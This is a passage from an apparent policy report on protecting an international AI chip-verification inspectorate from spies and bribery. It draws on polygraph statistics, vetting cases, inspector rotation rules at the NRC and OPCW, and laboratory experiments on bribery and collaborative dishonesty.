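On the sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail, and investigators have to check all of them to find the eight spies. At two weeks each, that would take one investigator about 64 years. The strict setting lets eight of the ten spies keep their jobs, even though it classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly.

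The same arithmetic applies to credit checks, interviews, software that looks for odd logins, and any other imperfect screen. Suppose a fraction r of the staff is disloyal, and a check flags a fraction s of them and a fraction f of the loyal staff. The share of flagged people who are disloyal is then

sr / (sr + f(1 − r))

On the sensitive setting, the check flags 80% of spies and about 16% of loyal staff. If 0.1% of staff are spies, then 0.5% of the people it flags are spies. For that share to reach half, the check would have to flag only 0.08% of loyal staff, one two-hundredth of the share it flags now.

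Polygraph screening might work better at an AI inspectorate than at a nuclear laboratory, because intelligence services would probably concentrate on a small staff with so much access, making spies a larger share of the people tested. If 10 of 200 inspectors were compromised, the sensitive setting would flag 8 of them and about 30 honest colleagues, so roughly one flagged person in five would be compromised. But these spies would probably also be better trained to beat the test. The council warned that people can deliberately alter every reaction a polygraph measures, and that a major adversary has the motive and resources to teach them how.

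A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In that case, if the 1,606 people who failed took another equally accurate test, about 6 spies and 256 loyal employees would fail again. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, since a nervous employee may fail both tests and a trained spy may pass both. The council saw good theoretical reasons to combine different kinds of screening but found no serious research on how well this works.

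It concluded that a failed polygraph should at most start an investigation and never be grounds for punishing anyone. It also said that polygraphs might deter some spies and prompt some confessions if people believed in them. But managers who also believe in them may relax other precautions.

The council cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can react to a polygraph as liars are expected to, which could be a problem for international staff. An honest Chinese inspector might fail because she expects her American examiner to suspect her, and an American questioned in Beijing might fail for the same reason.

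### The intern from Brazil

In April 2022 a man calling himself Viktor Muller Ferreira flew from Brazil to the Netherlands to start an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court had already accepted him, according to DutchNews.nl (2022). The Dutch security service, AIVD (2022), says he was really Sergey Cherkasov, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

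The court was investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine and crimes from the 2008 war in Georgia. An intern would have had access to its building and computer systems. The AIVD thought Cherkasov could also have recruited sources there and might have influenced criminal proceedings.

The AIVD stopped him by reporting him to the Dutch immigration service, which refused him entry and sent him back on the first flight to Brazil. The AIVD did not explain how it had identified him. Whatever checks the court made before accepting him had not exposed him, which is unsurprising because a false identity of this kind usually takes years to build. Infonews.ca reports that a document setting out his invented life story dated from around 2010, so he had had about twelve years to make the story convincing.

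The court was lucky that its host country wanted to protect it. If an AI inspectorate had its headquarters in the United States or China, the local security service might not disclose its own agents on the staff, or might refuse a visa to an inspector it considered too thorough. A better host would have good counterintelligence and few large AI data centres.

The same problem affects ordinary background checks. An international body has no police records or tax files, so it would have to ask the Chinese government about a Chinese applicant and the US government about an American. A reply that the Chinese applicant had no criminal record or suspicious debts would be useful evidence that she was not a thief or an American agent, but no evidence that she was not working for the Chinese government. A bad report would be equally hard to interpret, because governments also have reasons to smear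 honest people who might embarrass them.

Asking a rival government for information would not solve this. American intelligence might know which Chinese applicants were spies, but it would probably refuse to reveal its sources, so the verification body could not tell a real warning from an attempt to get rid of a good inspector. Governments that already have a right to refuse inspectors could use secret allegations to block more of them.

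Vetting is much less difficult for inspectors who openly work for their own governments, since those governments can do it. The multinational team that recounts the chips when the two sides disagree would need vetting that neither government controls.

### American loyalty checks at the United Nations

The UN once let the United States judge the loyalty of Americans on the UN's staff. By 1949, Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, was asking for American clearances despite objections from Russia, Canada and UN staff groups, according to the US National Archives' *Classification 138*. He later dismissed American employees whom the US government considered disloyal. Twenty-one appealed to the UN's Administrative Tribunal, which found that he had fired eleven illegally and awarded them about $180,000, as TIME reported in *Defeat for the U.S.* The eleven had refused to answer a US Senate committee's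 questions about communist or subversive activity, citing their constitutional right against self-incrimination.

The United States asked the UN General Assembly to overrule the tribunal. The International Court of Justice advised in *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954) that the Assembly had no right to withhold the compensation. The UN therefore had an independent body that could protect its staff from a powerful member, although only after they had lost their jobs.

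Meanwhile President Truman had made the clearances routine with *Executive Order 10422* (1953). In its amended form, the order required investigators to search the files of the FBI and other agencies for "derogatory information" about Americans whom the UN employed or was considering hiring. If they found any, the FBI carried out a full investigation. A Loyalty Board then gave an opinion on whether there was "reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty to the US government, and the Secretary of State passed the opinion on to the Secretary-General.

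The order acknowledged that only the Secretary-General could choose UN staff, but let the board send him damaging information before the accused person had a hearing. According to a record published by the U.S. Department of State, an official told the board that its information would help the Secretary-General get rid of "undesirable Americans".

The investigators found very few people with communist ties, according to the National Archives. A witness told a House committee that only one person had been dismissed on loyalty grounds by 1963, apparently leaving out Lie's earlier firings. But the witness added that organisations had in many cases decided not to hire someone because of the information they received. These people may never have learned why they were rejected, and they had no dismissal to challenge before a tribunal.

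American courts eventually stopped the programme. David Ozonoff, a doctor, wanted to work for the World Health Organization without a second loyalty investigation. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit ruled that the order violated applicants' right to free speech. People who hoped for a job there might avoid joining groups or expressing opinions that an investigator could hold against them.

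The second case concerned William Hinton, an American agriculture graduate who had written several books about China. He had received loyalty clearances in three consecutive years to advise a UN agency's grassland project in Inner Mongolia. His 1983 clearance took about twenty months, and the agency did not hire him that year. He returned to the project as an employee of the Chinese government instead.

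In *Hinton v. Devine* (1986), a federal district court in Pennsylvania found the whole order unconstitutional. The order did not define derogatory information or require anyone to check that it was true, and it covered every job, however minor. The government had argued that without the checks the UN might put a disloyal American on a "balanced" team and wrongly assume that he represented American interests. In making this argument, the government treated UN employees as national delegates, which members of an independent staff are not supposed to be.

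The court barred the US government from advising any international organisation on the loyalty of any American citizen (Roy, 1986, *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*). The government later moved to drop its appeal.

American free-speech law would not bind an international AI inspectorate, but the inspectorate could copy the protections these employees lacked. It could define in advance what counts against an applicant, verify any accusation, let the applicant respond before anyone acts on it, and set a deadline for the decision.

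The American loyalty programme also checked only Americans, so it could not catch the Russian nationals whom the FBI considered the main problem at the UN by 1975.

### Yearly checks and ignored warnings

The US Department of Energy keeps checking staff after hiring them. Its Human Reliability Program covers people with access to nuclear explosives, weapons-grade material and certain other sensitive work. Every year a supervisor reviews each person's conduct, medical staff assess their physical and mental health, and security officials review their record. A manager then considers the results together. Staff also take random drug and alcohol tests. Managers can immediately take someone off sensitive work while they look into a concern.

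Yearly reviews can pick up debts, drinking or a change of allegiance that began after the person was hired. But they depend on colleagues and supervisors being willing to report what they see, and *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes cases in which nobody did. The guide draws lessons for nuclear security from insider crimes in many kinds of organisation.

The most extreme case is Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. He had defended suicide bombing to colleagues and supervisors for years, yet his official evaluations were all positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, the army was short of psychiatrists, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his political statements would look like discrimination. His supervisors also knew that he would soon move to another base and no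 longer be their responsibility. Each base kept its own detailed files on him and destroyed them when he left.

An AI inspectorate could easily make the same mistakes. A manager with only four analysts who can read a data centre's logs will be reluctant to report one of them. If inspectors move between offices, each new supervisor needs to see the whole file, including the complaints the last supervisor avoided dealing with.

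Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders, in which 97% of the saboteurs had caused concern among supervisors or coworkers beforehand. The study looked only at people who went on to commit sabotage, so it doesn't show how many harmless employees also cause concern. If 5% of loyal employees do so in a given year, an organisation of 10,000 with ten saboteurs would have about 510 employees who caused concern, about 500 of them harmless. That is far too many to suspend, but managers could reasonably talk to each of them.

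In the same study, 92% of the attacks followed a dismissal, demotion, dispute or other bad experience at work. Bunn and Sagan argue that employers can reduce such resentment quite cheaply by acting on complaints, rewarding good work and dealing with bullying bosses.

Vetting is much less useful against threats, because someone with a spotless record can still be coerced. In 2004 thieves took the families of two Northern Bank managers in Northern Ireland hostage and forced the managers to help them steal about £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him. An inspector who reports that she signed a false pass under threat could face the same suspicion, which gives her a reason to keep quiet.

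### What a verification body could check itself

A compute verification body could do a fair amount of vetting without government records. It could contact an applicant's universities and former employers and ask them to suggest other people who knew her, since a spy will have prepared the references she supplies. This would catch crude lies about her past, but probably not someone like Cherkasov, who had spent years preparing his cover story.

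Financial disclosure would be more useful against bribery. Inspectors could list their income, property, debts and investments each year and agree in their contracts to let auditors see their bank records. If auditors examined a random 10% of the staff each year, someone who hid an investment for five years would have about a 41% chance of being audited at least once. But an audit would miss a bribe held by a cousin abroad. It would also miss a promise of a later job, so the body would still need a cooling-off period.

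Staff could also be required to declare job offers, gifts and private meetings with anyone from an inspected party or a foreign government. Bribery is hard to prove, but a photograph or a restaurant bill may be enough to prove an undeclared dinner with a data-centre manager. If failing to declare it were itself grounds for dismissal, corrupt staff would be more likely to be punished, even when nobody could trace any money. So that staff are not afraid to report bribe offers, an inspector who does so promptly should keep her job and her assignment, unless staying on the assignment would put her in danger.

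Inspectors under threat need a way to get help before they give in. The verification body could provide a confidential contact outside their chain of command, money for legal help or debts, and emergency relocation for their families. It could also let inspectors withdraw from a mission without giving a reason, so that withdrawing would not reveal that they had reported a threat. It could do little for relatives who live in the country making the threats and cannot leave. In that case, the best protection might be to keep the inspector away from that country's sites.

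The strictest checks should go to the people who can do the most damage. After the 2003 polygraph study, the Department of Energy narrowed its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. In a verification body with 400 staff, a check that wrongly flagged 16% of loyal people would cast suspicion on about 64 of them. If only 60 sensitive posts required the check, the number would fall to about 10, few enough to investigate properly.

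Stricter checks would apply to staff such as those who choose sites, keep the seals or run the database. An inspector who only reads serial numbers could be given simpler checks and access only to the records for her next visit. If she turned out to be disloyal, she could not leak the rest of the schedule.

The security staff who run the vetting need especially close supervision. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow while working in FBI counterintelligence, searched the bureau's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. According to Bunn and Sagan, he also knew how to avoid job moves that would have required a polygraph test. A verification body could keep records of investigations into its security staff in a separate system, run by someone outside their department, and log every search of the main system.

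## Rotating inspectors and limiting their tenure

Some disloyal people will get through any vetting, and some honest ones will become corrupt later. Rotation limits how much any of them can do for one company or state.

Rotation discourages corruption in two ways. An inspector and a data-centre manager who meet every month can start with small favours, learn to trust each other and go on to larger ones. If the inspector moves, the manager has to start again with a stranger who might report him. The stranger may also discover what her predecessor hid. Suppose an inspector has certified for years that a hall contains 10,000 chips when 500 are missing. An honest successor who looks for 50 serial numbers chosen at random has about a 92% chance of finding that at least one chip is missing. An inspector who expects a successor therefore runs a higher risk when she takes a bribe. She could still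 claim, however, that the chips were there when she last inspected the hall.

Employers can rotate inspectors or limit their tenure in several ways. A site limit moves an inspector to other sites after some years but lets her keep her job. Under random assignment, the employer draws a new inspector at random for each visit, as researchers did with auditors in Gujarat. A limit on total service requires inspectors to leave the organisation after a set time. An inspector with a seven-year limit on her service could still spend all seven years at the same data centre. Random assignment would prevent that, but on its own it would let her stay in the organisation for thirty years and end up running the office that assigns the other inspectors.

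Rotation is less helpful against spies, because a planted inspector who changes sites every year can leak the secrets of many data centres instead of just one.

### Bribes between strangers

In 1998 the German government told its departments to rotate staff in sensitive jobs. Abbink (1999) tested rotation in a laboratory at the University of Bonn in *Staff Rotation*, a working paper published in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. The figures here are from the working paper.

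One player acted as a firm and another as an official. The firm could offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, an invented currency, and paid a fee of 2 talers for making an offer. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount. She then made either an honest decision, which paid each of them 36 talers, or a dishonest one, which paid the firm 56 and the official 30 and cost each of the 16 other participants 3 talers. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings.

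If the firm pays a bribe of 6 talers and the official decides dishonestly, each ends up with 48. But the official would get 54 if she took the bribe and decided honestly. A selfish official would therefore do that, unless she hoped for more bribes in later rounds.

In the comparison group, which came from an earlier experiment with the same software, the same two people played together for 30 rounds. In the rotation group, the computer changed the pairs every round and nobody knew whom they were facing. The average bribe offered was about 44% lower with rotation, at 1.65 talers instead of 2.93. Dishonest decisions were two-thirds less frequent, occurring in 14.3% of rounds instead of 43.3%. Officials in the two groups turned down bribes about equally often, but those in the rotation group did less in return for them.

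Later experiments also found that rotation made officials less useful to bribers, but their results differed on whether it reduced attempts at bribery. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries reciprocated bribes less often when paired with strangers. Rotation led German firms to offer fewer and smaller bribes, but its effect on Chinese firms was not statistically significant. Chinese firms may have trusted strangers more, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a change. In an experiment by Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, officials committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered a bribe, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer bad decisions.

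Abbink's experiment doesn't justify expecting a two-thirds reduction among real inspectors. Most of the players were students, who earned about €18 on average for an hour and a half, and the instructions never mentioned bribery. The players also had no way to make a payment conditional. A real smuggler could pay an inspector half now and half after she files the report, which would give her a reason to keep her side of the deal even if they never meet again.

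The most important difference for a small inspectorate may be anonymity. Abbink secretly divided the players into groups of three firms and three officials, so a firm met the same official about every third round without knowing it. A data-centre manager who sees the same three inspectors in turn would recognise them and could resume his dealings with each.

### Real limits of five, seven and ten years

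The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors from an international secretariat. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American accounting law that Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, also has a rotation rule.

| | Limit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
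| NRC resident inspectors | Seven years at one plant until 2025, now ten | They can move to another plant, with no limit on total time in the job |
| OPCW professional staff | Seven years of total service, with some exceptions | They leave, and a few may return once |
| Lead audit partners of US listed companies | Five years in a row with one client | Another partner takes over, often at the same firm |

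The accounting rule replaces the partner but not the firm, which still wants to keep the client. The new partner may also be reluctant to announce that a colleague missed something for five years. Replacing the whole firm isn't enough either. Gujarat's usual system limited how long a plant could keep the same auditor, but false reports were still common, and a plant that had to give up one lenient auditor could hire another.

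The NRC has had most trouble with its limit because resident inspectors have to live near the plant. The seven-year rule forced them to move, which Commissioner Hanson said made the jobs harder to fill (*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025). In September 2025 the commissioners raised the limit to ten years, citing staffing (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2025). An NRC comparison with other agencies found that the most similar one, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, had dropped its limits.

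The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that one agency manual still set a seven-year maximum on inspectors' tenure, while a 2024 process allowed exceptions, partly for efficiency. The inspector general warned that this inconsistency could create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The NRC responded by removing the strict maximum and keeping the process that allowed exceptions.

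NRC staff argued that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity during a longer stay. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires resident inspectors to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. It also says managers should watch each inspector at work once a year and must record her objectivity in her annual review. It defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism, so an inspector with a grudge against a plant would also lack objectivity.

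These safeguards are easier to postpone than a fixed limit. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that the NRC's measure of "objectivity through diverse experience" was red, the worst rating, in 2025, the year the commissioners extended the limit. The agency blamed a government shutdown and expected the measure to recover in 2026. That explanation is reasonable, but an inspector who misses her week at another plant has one less chance to notice what has become abnormal at her own. Seven resident offices also fell below 90% of their intended staffing in 2025, an improvement on earlier years.

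### What the OPCW lost when people left

Limits on total service force out experts as well as corrupt staff. The OPCW calls itself a "non-career organisation", and its seven-year limit dates back to 1999 (OPCW, 2003). Its member states have repeatedly made exceptions. An earlier exception let some staff stay for inspections of weapons destruction, up to a total of ten years. By 2023 the members acknowledged that the limit might affect how well the secretariat could do its job (OPCW, 2023). They let the Director-General extend the service of up to ten people, one year at a time, for up to three years.

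OPCW's members agreed to further exceptions in *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024), which mentions the need to keep expertise specific to chemical weapons. OPCW (2025) then allowed the Director-General to open certain posts to former staff without the usual three-year wait. Former staff can return only once, for another seven years, and no more than 20 may hold posts at once. The organisation will review the policy in 2027.

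These decisions are good evidence that the OPCW needed more experience than its rule allowed, but they do not show whether the rule prevented corruption, which may not have been its main purpose. Limited tenure also frees posts for people from other countries, and the decisions repeatedly mention the goal of a wide geographical spread of staff.

An AI inspectorate that copied the rehiring rule would need to ask returning inspectors where they had spent the three years. An inspector could leave for a chip company, earn several times her old salary, and return to inspect her former colleagues. The inspectorate would need to vet her again and bar her from visiting that company's sites.

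A fixed departure date also gives an inspector less to lose from being dismissed. In the earlier bribery example, the inspector's job paid $65,000 a year more than her next best one. With seven years left, that extra pay is worth about $376,000, so a 10% risk of losing it would deter a bribe of up to about $38,000 without any other penalty. In her last year, it would deter only about $6,000. The verification body could partly make up for this with a pension that she would forfeit if anyone later discovered a false pass.

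### Twenty inspectors, four of them compromised

Suppose a verification body has 20 inspectors, 4 of whom serve the inspected party. If it draws one at random for a visit, the chance that she is compromised is 4/20, or 20%. If it draws two, the chance that both are compromised is

4/20 × 3/19 = 3.2%

Drawing a new inspector for each visit helps a lot against long-lasting violations. Suppose a company has to hide missing chips during five yearly visits, and any honest inspector would notice. If one inspector covers the site for all five years, the company has a 20% chance of drawing a compromised one and avoiding detection throughout. If a new inspector is drawn each year, the chance that all five are compromised is about 1 in 3,000.

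But random draws can make a single fraud easier. To get a false certificate that it has destroyed 500 chips, a company needs only one dishonest visit, and it can wait for a compromised inspector to be drawn. If one inspector is drawn at random for each of ten visits, there is an 89% chance that at least one visit is by a compromised inspector. With random pairs, there is still a 27% chance that both inspectors are compromised on at least one visit. The verification body should therefore choose the date for certifying destruction itself, so that the company can't hold back its broken chips until a compromised inspector arrives.

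Pairing inspectors is also less effective against leaks, because it takes only one compromised inspector to warn a site or steal its secrets. A random pair has a 37% chance of including at least one compromised inspector.

The 3.2% figure also assumes that the draw is fair and secret. A company that has bribed four inspectors knows which four they are, so if it can veto names it will reject honest ones:

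| | One inspector is compromised | Both members of a pair are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, secret draw | 20% | 3.2% |
| Host rejects 5 honest inspectors | 27% | 5.7% |
| Host rejects 10 honest inspectors | 40% | 13% |
| Host learns the names early and wins over a quarter of the honest inspectors drawn | 40% | 16% |
| Host controls the scheduler | 100% | 100% |

The assumption that a quarter of the honest inspectors could be won over is only illustrative, but it shows why a body should announce inspectors' names as late as possible. The scheduler is a far better target than any inspector, because she can send two compromised people to every important visit and honest ones everywhere else. The body would therefore also have to protect the draw that assigns inspectors from its own staff.

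The calculation also assumes that honest inspectors stay honest when paired with corrupt colleagues. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) found more corruption when groups made the decisions than when individuals did. About a third of random pairs would contain one honest and one compromised inspector, and if some of the honest inspectors gave in to their partners, the true risk could be well above 3.2%.

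### Rotating a small staff

Rotating inspectors out is hardest in a new field because a departing inspector may have no qualified successor. A pool of 20 inspectors with a seven-year service limit would need about three new people a year, even if nobody resigned early. If training took a year, about three of the 20 would always be trainees. A young AI inspectorate would do better to start with random assignment and limits on how long inspectors serve at one site, and to delay any limit on total service until it can replace departing inspectors.

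An AI inspectorate that rotates its inspectors would also have to match them to the equipment they know. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* gives two examples from a former instructor at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One of his students had worked on pressurised-water reactors for 30 years, but the NRC used him on boiling-water reactors, which have a different design. The NRC trained another student on boiling-water reactors and promptly posted him to a pressurised-water plant. An AI inspectorate could similarly waste an inspector's knowledge of Nvidia servers by sending her to a data centre that uses Google's own chips. It could instead draw inspectors at random from a separate pool for each type of hardware, but a company would then need to bribe fewer people, so the pools should not be too small.

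People who check serial numbers and seals could change sites at every visit, while the few analysts who can read a data centre's logs stay at headquarters and receive files from randomly chosen sites. With ten analysts, a company would have a 10% chance of getting the same one twice in a row. The analysts would not have to move house, the requirement that made the NRC's posts so hard to fill. However, if the logs were too sensitive to leave the building, the analysts would have to travel to the sites.

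Sites that need inspectors all year could replace one member of each pair at a time. If each person stayed two years and one left every year, one of the two would always know the building. No pair would work together for more than a year, but the host would have two years to befriend each inspector.

Handovers can pass on bad habits as well as knowledge. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) sets out a process for giving new inspectors site knowledge, and the NRC typically allows about three months of overlap between the outgoing and incoming inspectors (NRC 2026). A corrupt inspector could use those months to persuade her replacement that certain rooms are not worth inspecting. An AI inspectorate could have the new inspector make her own count before she meets the outgoing inspector or reads her notes. If her count differs from her predecessor's, the inspectorate can question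 the outgoing inspector before she leaves.

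## Dividing duties and requiring more than one person

Separation of duties splits an inspection so that no one person can complete it alone. This limits how much a corrupt inspector can do in a single inspection, whereas rotation limits how long she can serve one company. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present for a sensitive act, such as fitting a seal. Separation of duties and the two-person rule both force a briber to deal with more people, but they work only if those people would stop or report each other.

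### The agency that earned money from the rigs it inspected

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased offshore oilfields, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the drilling rigs. It took in more than $9 billion in oil and gas royalties in the 2007 financial year, according to *Oil and Gas Royalties* (2008) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Mineral Revenues* (2008) explains that the oil companies reported their own production volumes.

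The government took some of its royalties in oil or gas instead of cash, and MMS employees sold the oil and gas. In July 2006 the Interior Department Office of Inspector General began investigating these employees after a confidential source alleged that they often attended oil-industry social events and accepted gifts. *Drilling the Taxpayer* (2008), published by the campaign group POGO, quotes the investigators' finding that between 2002 and 2006 nearly a third of the programme's staff had socialised with, and taken gifts from, companies they were doing business with.

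In May 2010 the inspector general reported on a different part of MMS, the drilling inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana. Some had accepted sports tickets, meals and hunting trips from the companies they inspected. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there and found no violations. The report appeared a month after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed eleven workers in the Gulf of Mexico, but it did not concern that rig.

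The Interior Department then divided MMS into three. One bureau leased the seabed, another inspected the rigs, and an office collected the money. The people in charge of safety no longer had to worry that a strict rule would reduce their agency's revenue.

But neither scandal depended on that conflict. The Lake Charles inspectors could have taken the same gifts at an agency that only did inspections. Many of them had worked on the same platforms before joining MMS and had friends in the industry, and reorganising the agency would not have ended those friendships.

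The US government has a similar conflict over AI chips, because the Commerce Department both promotes and restricts American exports. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. An official who found that a customer had lied could therefore cost the government money. Moving end-use checks to an agency with no interest in exports would reduce the pressure from superiors, but that agency would still need rules on gifts and on the jobs its officials take after leaving.

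### Splitting up an inspection

A verification body can also divide the work within a single inspection:

| Stage | Who does it | How somebody else can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the site | Selection staff who never visit sites | Auditors compare the visits with the tips received and the records of random draws |
| Visiting | Inspectors who learn the site shortly before they leave | Photographs of racks and serial numbers go straight to the analysts |
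| Fitting seals and monitors | Technicians who do not count chips | Different technicians examine the equipment on the next visit |
| Analysing | Analysts who did not visit the site | Another analyst works on the same data without seeing the first one's conclusions |
| Approving | Officials who can comment on a finding but not edit it | The original finding stays on file beside the decision |

The right-hand column matters more than the middle one. Suppose each of the five people has a 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that all five are is about 1 in 3.2 million, but the chance that at least one is compromised is 23%. If each person accepts what she receives without checking it, one corrupt person can spoil the inspection, and dividing the work makes that more likely. The body gets closer to the 1 in 3.2 million figure only if somebody at another stage can notice a false count or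 a missing tip.

Some overlaps between duties are weaker checks than they look. If an inspector reports 10,000 chips in a hall that contains 9,500, analysts who compare her count with the building's power use might miss the 5% shortfall, because power use varies with the work the chips are doing. Photographs of every serial number would be a better check, provided the analysts could tell that the photographs came from the right hall and showed working servers.

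Dividing the work also loses information. An analyst who has never seen a building may not realise that the photographs leave out a corridor. An inspector who notices that the site manager seems nervous has nowhere on a form to record it. The verification body could let the two talk once both have filed their findings and can no longer quietly change them.

An inspection body that divides duties also needs to watch the people whose work connects the stages. A database administrator may be able to read the site list, edit the inspectors' counts and delete the analysts' warnings. If one person has all that access, splitting the work into separate jobs gives little protection.

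### What another person adds

Suppose each person who receives a corrupt offer has a probability q of reporting it, whatever the others do. If k people must all agree, the chance that at least one of them reports the offer is

1 − (1 − q)^k

With q at 20%, three people give a 48.8% chance of a report and five give 67.2%.

Suppose a smuggler needs a false pass for 130 servers. At the profit reported in the Taiwan case, the pass is worth about $37 million to him. Each person he approaches wants $150,000, which he pays only if nobody reports him. If somebody does, he loses $10 million in fines and seized goods.

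| People who must agree | Chance that someone reports the offer | Smuggler's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $27.5 million |
| 3 | 48.8% | $13.8 million |
| 5 | 67.2% | $5.2 million |
| 7 | 79% | −$0.4 million |

The cost of the extra bribes adds little deterrence, since seven bribes cost only about $1 million in total. Nearly all the deterrence comes from the risk of exposure, which would do little to stop a government that could deny everything and carry on.

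The calculation also depends on people deciding independently. If five close colleagues always make the same choice, the chance of a report stays at 20%. A report can even be less likely from five people than from one. If each expects someone else to speak up, and each person's chance of reporting falls from 20% to 4% as a result, the chance that at least one of the five reports is about 18%.

### Pairs in the laboratory

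Many anti-corruption guides recommend the "four-eyes principle", under which at least two people must approve a decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested it on 192 participants at the University of Munich. A player acting as a briber could send an official up to 12 units of play money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour worth 16 units, which cost her 4 units and the public 24, or keep the money and do nothing.

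Some officials decided alone, while others had to agree with a partner. Partners who disagreed chose again and, if they still disagreed, exchanged text messages for a minute. After that, either partner could block the deal by continuing to refuse. If two people decide independently and each accepts a deal 25% of the time, both should accept about 6% of the time.

Corrupt deals instead succeeded more often with two officials than with one. The success rate was 25% with one official and 47% with two, when each of the two received as much as a single official would have. When the two had to split the bribe, the rate was still 42%. Bribers offered larger bribes to these pairs, apparently because they expected sharing to be a problem.

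Schikora thinks pairs were better at working out how to make money. An official earns most in any one round by taking the bribe and doing nothing in return. But the same people played together for ten rounds, and a briber who gets nothing may stop paying. In the partners' messages, arguments about profit displaced concern for the public.

The experiment therefore partly measured how reliably officials repaid a bribe, as well as whether they would take one. Officials also had nobody to report an offer to, so a partner could block the deal but could not get the briber or a colleague punished. Making that punishment possible is much of the reason for sending a second inspector. The result gives good reason to doubt that a veto alone will keep two people honest, but it is weak evidence about pairs who can report each other.

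Other experiments have given mixed results. *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024) cites a study by Frank and colleagues in which groups of three offered more bribes than individuals and were more likely to accept them. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch put two people on the briber's side, which made no difference when the players met once but reduced bribery when they met repeatedly. A chip seller might therefore reduce bribery by requiring two managers to approve every payment to an outside agent.

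In Verbel's own experiment, an official could enrich herself and one other player at a third player's expense. In one version she decided alone, and in another she could accept a bribe from the player who would benefit. The payoffs were identical, but officials were 9 percentage points more likely to be corrupt when the decision was shared, perhaps because they felt less responsible for it. They shared it with a briber rather than with a second inspector, so the result helps explain why bribery is tempting more than it helps predict how two inspectors would behave.

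In *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, Lambsdorff uses six examples, including the four-eyes principle, to illustrate the criticism that anti-corruption measures can be costly, ineffective or counterproductive.

### When agreement pays

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, had pairs of people in Germany roll dice in private. One player rolled and reported a number. The other saw that report, then rolled and reported a number too. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros. Otherwise they earned nothing.

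Honest pairs would have matched about 17% of the time. The 20 pairs in the main version reported a match 82% of the time, and half of the players who rolled second claimed one in all 20 rounds. People who played both roles themselves also lied, but less than pairs did, reporting a match 55% of the time.

Lying seems to have spread within the pairs. In five of them, the player who rolled first reported a six every time, and all five partners claimed a match every time. In the other 15 pairs, only five partners did. Perhaps partners took a suspicious run of sixes as a sign that nobody would object. A repeat of the experiment in Britain gave similar results, although another team's replication found a smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*.

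When the player who rolled second got a flat €1 whatever she reported, matches fell sharply, to about 42%. That is still far above the honest rate, so some people lied only to benefit a partner. Paying the first player a flat amount instead reduced matches by about as much, even though the second player still decided whether there was a match.

A verification body could easily recreate the dice game by accident if it tried to encourage accuracy by paying two inspectors a bonus whenever their counts agreed. The easiest way to earn the bonus would be for one inspector to copy the other. Gujarat's accuracy bonuses avoided this by comparing auditors' results with those of separate back-checkers, and an AI inspectorate could do the same.

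Dice games may exaggerate the danger. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, combined data from 123 experimental treatments and 10,923 participants. Groups lied more in laboratories than in field studies, and less when their lies hurt a third party. Lies in the dice game only took money from the experimenter's budget, whereas an inspector who believes that a false pass could help someone build a dangerous AI system has a much better reason to be honest. Leib and colleagues also found that people lied more when their partners did, and more as a task went on, which is an argument for changing partners often.

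### What makes a second inspector independent

A second inspector may add little protection if both inspectors have the same incentives. For example, the visitors to Chief Telecom came from two companies that both wanted the sale. A better second inspector would work for someone who gains from discovering the truth, such as the other side in a treaty. Her salary would not depend on the result, and the first inspector would have no say in choosing or promoting her.

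Aarhus University's *Communication increases collaborative corruption* describes two experiments in which partners who could talk were more dishonest than those who could not, even when they talked only about unrelated things. *Punishing the whole group not just the individual*, also from Aarhus University, describes a separate study in which groups were no more dishonest than individuals, most likely because their members could not communicate.

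Inspectors who travel together for a week will talk, but each could count her own sample of chips and send the result to headquarters before discussing it. An inspector who had agreed to hide a shortage would then have to persuade her partner before the count began, and an honest partner could report the attempt. Sending the numbers separately would also prevent a senior inspector from altering a junior one's figures before headquarters received them.

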